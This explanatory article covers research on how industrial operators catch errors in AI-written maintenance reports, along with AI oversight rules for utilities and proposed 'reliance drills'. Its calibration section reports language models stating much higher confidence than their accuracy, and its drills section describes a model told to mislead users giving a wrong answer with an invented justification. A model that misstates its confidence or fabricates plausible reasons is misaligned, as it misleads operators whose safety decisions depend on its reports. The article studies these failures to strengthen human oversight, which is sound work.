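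UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, told WAM that "inaction is not an oversight – it is a choice". This is probably true of some companies, but it is too harsh on a ministry where nobody has the job of reading the alerts. An unanswered alert also does not necessarily show under-reliance, because a company may believe the alert and still prefer not to pay for the repair. That company has judged the interpretation correctly. A more convincing notice would not change its decision, but a legal duty to repair the leak might.

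## Which report designs help readers catch errors

Most operators want to know when an interpretation is wrong, unlike a company that has already decided against a repair. A report's design can make errors easier or harder to notice.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people catch AI errors, separates scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification and reliance. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured the other two. If a design makes people accept fewer wrong answers, it may therefore have helped them find errors, or only made them suspicious of everything. Researchers can tell which only if they also count how often people accept right answers.

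### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly. Each question came with a prepared answer from an AI system called Theta. Theta was right on four of the eight, but the participants didn't know that. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, some included three links to web pages, some included both and some neither. The last row of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

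| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participant's answer correct | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They also seem to have made people feel that the matter was settled. When Theta was wrong, 65% of participants who saw only the answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw an explanation. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what plant operators want.

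The best design depends on how often the system is wrong. If only 10% of answers were wrong and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would be correct 72% of the time with explanations, 69% with sources and 74% with both. But these figures count all mistakes equally. Sources alone would be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer were at least about seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one, and a missed bearing failure can easily be that much more harmful than an unnecessary second look.

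Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. The sources were mostly accurate, but when Theta was wrong, people who opened one still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources and ignored them. In the cost formula for checks, d (the probability that a check reveals the error) was therefore no more than about 37%, even for people who had chosen to check. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1).

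Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Brazil was said to hold more than two thirds of South America's people, but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. Participants still accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

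Asking the chatbot again may not help much either. In a preliminary study, 16 participants repeated their questions to ChatGPT with follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. One reason they gave was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Some users of the factory chatbot also relied on this test.

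### Showing uncertainty for the whole answer or its parts

A report can also show how uncertain the AI system is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried this with 192 people, most of them university graduates and none of them in medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web in a side panel, and the software logged whether they did. There were four groups of 48:

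- **No uncertainty.** The answer alone.
- **Whole answer.** A bar with one percentage for the entire answer.
- **Reasoning steps.** A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Words.** Red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

None of the displays made people reliably more or less accurate. All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly.

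The diagram of reasoning steps had the largest effect on checking, and it made people check less. People who saw it opened links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Both groups agreed with the AI about equally often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. But its percentages came from the same model as the answer, so they didn't verify anything. If a plant's reports show reasoning steps with a percentage for each, fewer operators may go and inspect the equipment.

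The word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it was one of about ten measures compared between the groups, so it could be due to chance. The shading also shows how probable each word was, which can differ from how likely the diagnosis is to be right. A model can give both "pit" and "defect" a low probability because either word would fit the same diagnosis, and it can give the name of the wrong pump a high probability.

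The single bar made people slightly less confident in their own answers but had no reliable effect on agreement or logged checking. The researchers left the model's percentages uncorrected because current systems tend to be overconfident. More accurate percentages might have worked better.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld conclusions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three designs in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups each saw it with one change, which was a reminder to verify it, highlighting on the uncertain words, or the removal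 of the conclusion so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning (an "implicit answer").

The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighted words | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 10 | 27 | 14 | 21 |

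People followed wrong advice less often with all three designs. With highlighted words and implicit answers, they also seem to have followed right advice less often, so part of the gain may come from general distrust. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio between the first two rows, but no design reliably improved it for the jars.

The disclaimer may be less effective than this result suggests. The researchers tested this ratio 12 times, across three designs and four measures, and found one reliable improvement. If the tests were independent and no design had any effect, at least one result would look reliable by chance 46% of the time. The experiment also took only about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues point out that people may learn to ignore a warning they see all the time, as they do with alarms. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most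 mixed effects of the designs they reviewed. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

Specific warnings look more promising. According to the same review, descriptions of where a particular AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A plant could replace "AI can make mistakes" with something like "this model often mistakes cavitation for bearing damage", if its own records show this is true.

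When the conclusion was withheld in the jar experiment, the share of people who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%, and the relative time they spent on the advice nearly doubled. Some apparently decided that the advice wasn't worth the arithmetic, and an operator in an alarm flood would probably decide the same.

### Cheap checks and deciding first

Two older findings help explain these results. In maze experiments published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Bo and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people don't engage with an explanation that is harder to understand than the task itself. Theta's explanations were easy to read but gave people no quick way to test the answer unless the explanations contradicted themselves. For a bearing, readers can check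 the answer in seconds if the report prints the estimated knock rate next to the calculated one, but not if it only explains how bearings wear out.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" on decisions about nutrition. Cognitive forcing methods include asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion. They reduced over-reliance but required extra effort.

Readers who decide on their own answer first can still follow wrong advice. All the participants in the LSAT experiment committed to an answer before seeing any advice, yet those given plain advice followed it in 56% of the cases where it was wrong and differed from their own answer. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much deciding first helped. Confidence was not a reliable safeguard either, because on the logic questions it rose more when people had wrongly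 followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice.

If operators write down their own diagnosis before they open the AI report, the plant can also measure over-reliance directly, by later counting how often they gave up a correct diagnosis after reading the report. Writing the diagnosis down first is realistic for a weekly maintenance review, but not for an upset that has to be under control within minutes.

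### Longer answers and more confident wording

People judge an answer partly by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence, according to UC Irvine, 2025) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an LLM's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. The answers came from older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o).

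The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by pairing one of each and counting how often the right one had received the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' normal explanations reached only 59 to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw, reached 75 to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations left out.

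In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34), and short ones more than a bare "I am sure that the answer is A". But the extra text did not help them recognise errors; they ranked the pairs correctly 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. An LLM that expands a diagnosis from 30 words to 100 may therefore make it more convincing without making it easier to check.

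Wording also had a strong effect on trust. People trusted "I am not sure" less than "I am somewhat sure", and that less than "I am sure". They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal probability, though the researchers found this by selecting judgements in which the two happened to match, not by running a separate experiment. Matched wording didn't improve the participants' own answers to the exam questions, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. Operators can use matched wording to decide which claims to check, but they still need a way to check them.

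### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Chatbots don't normally show their internal probabilities. An operator can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a number, but that number is often wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain fairly accurate internal information about whether they are right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the models' internal processing to align the two made the stated confidence four to seven times better calibrated, but an ordinary chatbot user can't make that adjustment.

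*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when its input was clean and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Because overconfidence varies with the model and its input, operators need to know which model they are using and what kind of input it receives.

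The gap between 98% and 82% can change a decision. Opening the bearing in the first pump example was worth the cost only if the diagnosis had more than a 13% chance of being wrong. A manager who believed the 98% would put that chance at 2% and leave the bearing closed. If the chance were actually 18%, opening the bearing would save $6,840 on average and cost $5,000.

Other tests from 2026 had worse results. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 10% of the problems. Unsolved problems are much harder than routine maintenance questions, and selecting problems with high estimates makes the gap larger. But a plant could rely on similar overestimates if it let an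 LLM decide which diagnoses to handle without an engineer.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may be useless for choosing what to check. If a model is right 82% of the time and reports 82% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but gives the reader no reason to check one answer before another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, on the narrow task of guessing which text a teenager had written. For five of six models, stated confidence either did not distinguish them or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

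A newer or more accurate model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. However, two models did better than the human tester, and more reasoning generally helped. Training may be one cause of overconfidence. *Position* (2026) cites research from 2025 and 2026 in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

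OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies want their models to behave, both ask models to be honest about uncertainty. The Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. The constitution asks Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid sounding more or less confident than it is. The calibration tests suggest that models don't always meet these goals. Both documents are also general, so a plant should give the LLM specific instructions about what to write when a sensor is missing.

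A plant can also check the stated confidence against its own inspection records. If 200 past diagnoses had a stated confidence of 95% and inspections later showed that 30 were wrong, operators should read "95%" as 85% until the plant changes the model.

### One pump report, written twice

The following two reports use the same invented data. The pump has the same bearing as in the first example, so a pit in its outer ring should cause about 76 knocks a second. The first version is the kind of paragraph an LLM typically writes:

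> Pump P-12 shows clear signs of bearing deterioration. Vibration has risen 20% this week and the bearing is running hotter, which indicates a pitted outer ring (confidence 96%). Without intervention, the bearing is likely to fail within three weeks. We recommend replacing it on Friday to avoid unplanned downtime.

The second version presents the evidence separately:

This example report on pump P-12 covers Monday 06:00 to Thursday 06:00 and separates readings from inferences. The readings show that vibration rose from 3.0 to 3.6 mm/s (trace V-12), bearing temperature rose from 61 to 64 °C, and the air in the pump hall warmed from 19 to 22 °C (traces T-12 and T-01). Inlet pressure readings have been missing since Tuesday 14:10 (trace P-11). The fault model identified a pit in the outer ring as a possible cause, but it estimated 52 knocks a second, and a pit should cause 76 (model log, Thursday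 06:00). Another possible cause is cavitation, in which low inlet pressure lets vapour bubbles form and collapse inside the pump. The missing pressure readings would help to rule this out. Recording the vibration for ten seconds today would help to decide between the two causes. A clear peak at 76 knocks a second would support the pit, while broad noise without that peak would support cavitation. The data do not support an estimate of the failure date.

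Every reading in the first version is correct. But the bearing warmed only as much as the air around it, so the temperature is hardly evidence of damage. The first version also leaves out the large gap between the knock rates, which is a reason to doubt the diagnosis. An operator who followed that report could replace an undamaged bearing without fixing the pump's cavitation.

The second version looks better to an engineer, but that doesn't prove that it works. The table lists the closest evidence for each change.

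| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Link each claim to a trace | Partly tested. Web sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but most people never opened them (Kim and colleagues). |
| Show that the knock rates disagree | Partly tested. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but there were only three such answers (Kim and colleagues). |
| Remove the confidence figure | Indirect. Stated confidence can be far too high (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*), but nobody tested removing it. |
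| Name the missing sensor | Indirect. Hospital staff did badly when BT-45's summaries left out sensor faults. |
| Name a rival cause and a deciding observation | Untested. The closest result is that descriptions of an AI system's weak points helped people catch errors (Blanchard and colleagues). |
| Separate readings from inference | Untested |
| Give the time window | Untested |
| Decline to give a failure date | Untested |

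Some evidence points against the second version. It is about three times as long as the first, and length alone made people more confident in the LLM's answers. Readers might also rely on its orderly layout instead of checking, as they did with the diagram of reasoning steps. The instruction to make a recording is meant to prevent this by sending someone to the pump. And people may not act on a contradiction they are shown, since annotations that conflicted with a wrong prediction did not help the nurses.

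The links are probably the easiest part to improve. Few people open them, so the report should print the decisive numbers next to the claim, as the second version does with 52 and 76. A small chart of the trace beside the text might work better, but it is untested, as is the combination of chatbot and dashboard proposed for factory managers.

Most of the participants in this research were not operators. The four main experiments recruited people through Prolific, and the tasks involved quiz questions, logic puzzles and jars of beans. Some researchers deliberately chose questions that participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. An experienced operator would notice at once that 52 and 76 don't match and might need less help from the layout, but would also have less time.

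A plant can test which of two report formats helps its operators catch more errors by giving them past cases in both formats, including some with wrong diagnoses. If operators accept 80% of the wrong diagnoses in the first format, the plant needs about 135 judgements of wrong diagnoses in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 65% in the second. Fifteen operators could provide these by each judging nine wrong diagnoses per format, though repeated judgements by the same person provide slightly less information than judgements by different people.

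## What authorities and auditors require of infrastructure operators

Plants that test how well their staff catch AI errors do so voluntarily. Authorities have begun to tell companies that supply power, water and gas how to handle AI, but little of this is binding yet. The most detailed guidance is voluntary, the European Union's binding rules don't apply until December 2027, and New York has only asked its utilities for information. Both the guidance and the EU rules rely on a responsible person to catch the AI's errors, but neither sets a minimum for how many that person must catch.

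### Voluntary guidance for control systems

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and generators. The guidance is for companies that own or run critical infrastructure, and a disclaimer makes all of it voluntary.

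The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems, because LLMs can invent plausible but false information. This advice doesn't rule out an LLM that only writes reports, since it doesn't formally make the decision. But the agencies also warn that false information can lead decision makers into unsafe conditions and damage equipment. For example, an operator might close a valve because of a sentence the LLM invented.

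The agencies hold people responsible for safety in every case. They want a human involved wherever AI directly controls equipment, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. If the AI only makes recommendations, they suggest sending the recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. This is easy to do, but it adds little protection if the approver has read only the AI's report.

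CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. It also claims that human oversight keeps people in training, but that depends on what the oversight involves. An operator who approves 20 recommended valve settings a day doesn't practise working out the right setting. CISA doesn't say how quickly skills fade or how often people should practise. A plant could measure how quickly its operators' skills fade by running a simulator session without the AI every year and comparing the results with those from before it introduced the AI.

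The agencies advise companies to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they return to conventional automation or manual control, and to explain in their emergency procedures how to bypass the AI. But if nobody on the night shift has run the unit by hand for three years, manual control may be more dangerous than a mediocre AI system. Operators also have to notice when the AI has failed. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did not notice that their alarm software had stalled.

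A model can also become less accurate as the plant changes, which engineers call drift. For a system that predicts equipment downtime, the agencies suggest a statistical check for unusual predictions. In an invented example, the predictions average 20 hours a month with a standard deviation of 4. A check with limits three standard deviations from the average would flag predictions below 8 or above 32 hours. It would not flag a model that kept predicting 20 hours while the equipment wore out. To catch that, the plant has to compare the predictions with the actual downtime.

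The guidance is weaker on explanations. It advises operators to request AI output that documents how the system reached its result, but says nobody knows whether current explanation tools are good enough for control systems. In Kim and colleagues' quiz experiment, explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

In a fictional example in the guidance, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk listed for poor predictions is replacing equipment too early. The example omits a more dangerous error, a generator that fails without a warning, although the agencies say elsewhere that operators may miss safety information when the AI misses it. The example also requires false alarms to be "rare" without giving a number. A company that copies it should add a maximum for missed failures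 and one for false alarms.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Running a shampoo factory is not a listed use, though AI built into the factory's machinery may fall under separate product rules.

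Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly, particularly when a system gives them information or recommendations for their own decisions. This concern was already in the first draft, the 2021 proposal. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) quotes its passage about people "automatically relying or over-relying" on AI output.

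The utility itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a utility that buys a tool in 2026 may not have to comply for years.

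Being able to "remain aware" of automation bias is a modest requirement. A supplier could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, though general warnings were among the least effective designs that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. The Act also requires suppliers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure measures the AI alone, not how well people catch its errors.

### When a report counts as a safety component

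Whether any of this applies to a tool that only writes reports depends on whether the tool is a "safety component". The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines this as a component that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The preamble adds that in critical infrastructure, such components directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but the infrastructure can run without them. The table applies these definitions to four hypothetical tools at a water or gas supplier.

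| Tool | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model that monitors water pressure and warns of a burst main | Probably | The preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. |
| An LLM that condenses gas leak alarms into the only message operators see | Probably | If it leaves out an alarm, people may be in danger. |
| An LLM that explains alarms operators also see in full | Unclear | Its errors are dangerous mainly if operators stop reading the alarms themselves. |
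| An LLM that writes a monthly report on energy costs | No | An error costs money but endangers nobody. |

A report-writing tool is therefore usually not a safety component, but it can be one if safety depends on what the report contains. Courts have not yet ruled on this interpretation.

One way a supplier can argue that its tool is not high-risk is to describe it as for information only, because the classification depends on the intended use. This protects the supplier better than the utility. If a utility connects a general chatbot to its leak alarms and so turns it into a high-risk system, the utility takes on the supplier's duties.

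The supplier can also use an exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, provided they pose no significant risk and don't materially influence the decision. A summary that seems preparatory can still strongly influence a decision by omitting information, as BT-45's summaries did by leaving out sensor faults. A supplier who claims this exemption for a control room tool should have to show that operators make the same decisions without it.

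### New York's inquiry into utilities

New York's inquiry into how utilities use AI began with an order of 17 September 2026. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls the inquiry an audit, but the order contains questions and concerns, with no findings about how any utility uses AI. The "growing dependency" is therefore the regulator's reason for the inquiry, not a finding.

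The New York Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their AI policies and procedures. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the Commission will judge these procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. Its concerns include invented information, wrong settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The first inventory was due in mid-November, and utilities must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order is mandatory, unlike the guidance from CISA and its partners, but so far it requires only disclosure. The Commission will use the filings to decide what further rules are needed.

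National Grid said it was reviewing the inquiry, would provide the inventory, and has controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. Neither utility said in its statement whether staff notice when the AI is wrong.

The inventories may also miss tools that only summarize data, because the order defines AI as systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". A utility could argue that an LLM that only describes last night's readings does none of these. The Commission could prevent this by asking explicitly about summaries.

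Connecticut may go further. In October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel asked the utility regulator for a similar review, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In their petition, they asked how much human oversight each AI system has. That is a better question than whether a policy exists, but a utility could answer "an engineer approves every recommendation" without knowing whether the engineer has ever caught a mistake.

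### Oversight that exists only on paper

Critics of such rules argue that oversight exists only on paper if the person responsible lacks the time, data or skill to find an error. At Ben Yosef's gas plant, an operator would have had only about seven minutes to read the report, judge it and act. The reader of the wind turbine summary had no wind speeds to check it against. An operator who is out of practice at diagnosing faults may miss an error even with enough time and data.

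Making a person responsible for an automated system settles who has to answer for an accident, but does little to prevent one if the job is badly designed. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian even though a human driver was at the wheel. Its software had not been built to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Hunter and colleagues cite the police, who said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the driver had watched the road. The driver was there to catch this kind of error, but it is hard to stay attentive during hours of watching a machine that rarely needs help.

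The objection holds for many workplaces, but it doesn't show that human oversight is useless everywhere. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 50 are wrong (the numbers are invented). A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets five through, and one who catches 10% lets 45 through. Both sign the same 1,000 forms, so an inspector who reads only the procedures can't tell them apart.

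The difference can be measured, though, most easily by counting rejections. If random checks show that about 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer rejected only five of the 1,000, the reviewer caught at most about 10% of the errors, and possibly fewer, since some of the rejected recommendations may have been correct. A high number of rejections proves less, because a reviewer who distrusts everything would also reject many.

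### Planting errors to see who notices

Hunter and colleagues propose a more direct measurement, the reliance drill, in which an investigator secretly puts a mistake into AI advice and watches whether the user rejects it. Companies already test their staff in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails. A drill has five steps, which a plant could apply to its maintenance reports like this:

1. **Choose the error.** An engineer changes one sentence of a pump report to "inlet pressure was normal all week", although the sensor has sent no readings since Tuesday.
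2. **Assess the risk.** The engineer confirms that the pump is healthy and that the work-order software can block any order based on the false report.
3. **Run the drill.** The operator passes by reporting the error, and fails by approving the report.
4. **Look for harm.** The engineer corrects the report, tells the operator about the drill and makes sure that nobody else acted on the false version.
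5. **Correct the cause.** One failure leads to a warning, and repeated failures to a training course. If most people fail, the plant changes the procedure or stops using the AI.

The most important choice in designing a drill is which error to include. If no operator could have found the error, a failed drill shows only that it was well hidden. The plant therefore needs to know how well operators handle the same case without AI, as in the joint tests of people and AI that Morey and colleagues recommend.

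An LLM can also generate the errors itself. GPT-4o Mini normally answered a question about a heart defect correctly, but when Hunter and colleagues told it to mislead the user, it gave a wrong answer and made up a plausible reason. Generating errors this way saves work, but in a plant an engineer should still choose the error, because the LLM might produce one that is dangerous to act on.

Drills can also test the objection about time, data and skill. If operators catch a planted error in ten minutes but miss it in two, they need more time rather than training. If they miss it only when the report leaves out the raw readings, the plant should include them. Blaming individuals after every failure would hide these causes.

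So far this is only a proposal. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial with at least 150 medical students, in which one group would work without AI, one with AI, and one with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback. Until someone runs such a trial, there is good reason to use drills to measure over-reliance, but it is plausible and unproven that they also reduce it.

### Live drills and simulators

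A live drill is the most realistic kind because people don't know it is happening, but it is also the only kind that can cause an accident. Hunter and colleagues advise caution where decisions are rushed or irreversible, or where few safeguards exist. A control room during an upset can meet all three conditions. They suggest that managers schedule drills away from emergencies, or that some staff be allowed to suspend them. For nuclear command and control, they rule out live drills entirely.

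Even a safe drill can make staff anxious about being tricked, or lead them to reject correct advice or turn to unmonitored chatbots on the internet. In a plant, an operator may also mistake a real warning for a drill and ignore it, so the plant should never put deliberate errors in alarms and should promise its operators that it won't.

Live drills also produce little data if they are rare enough to be safe. For emails that doctors send to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest altering about one in 1,000. If 15 operators each read ten AI reports a shift and work 200 shifts a year, that rate gives 30 drills a year, or two per operator. If the operators caught 21 of the 30 errors, the plant's true catch rate could be from about 50% to 85%. These results are enough to detect a serious problem at the plant, but two drills per operator are far too few to judge any one person.

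A simulator can present dozens of errors in a week without risk to anyone. It can also test errors of omission, which are too dangerous to create in a running plant. To simulate a failure like FirstEnergy's, the instructor can silence the alarms without telling the crew and time how long they take to notice. As with joint tests, however, people who expect errors look more carefully than they would on an ordinary night shift.

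It makes sense to use simulators for anything an operator must act on within minutes, and live drills for maintenance reports, where the plant can stop a work order before the work starts. New York's Commission could ask utilities to include the results in their twice-yearly reports. It would then have to review the planted errors, because a utility that planted only obvious ones could report a catch rate of 100%.
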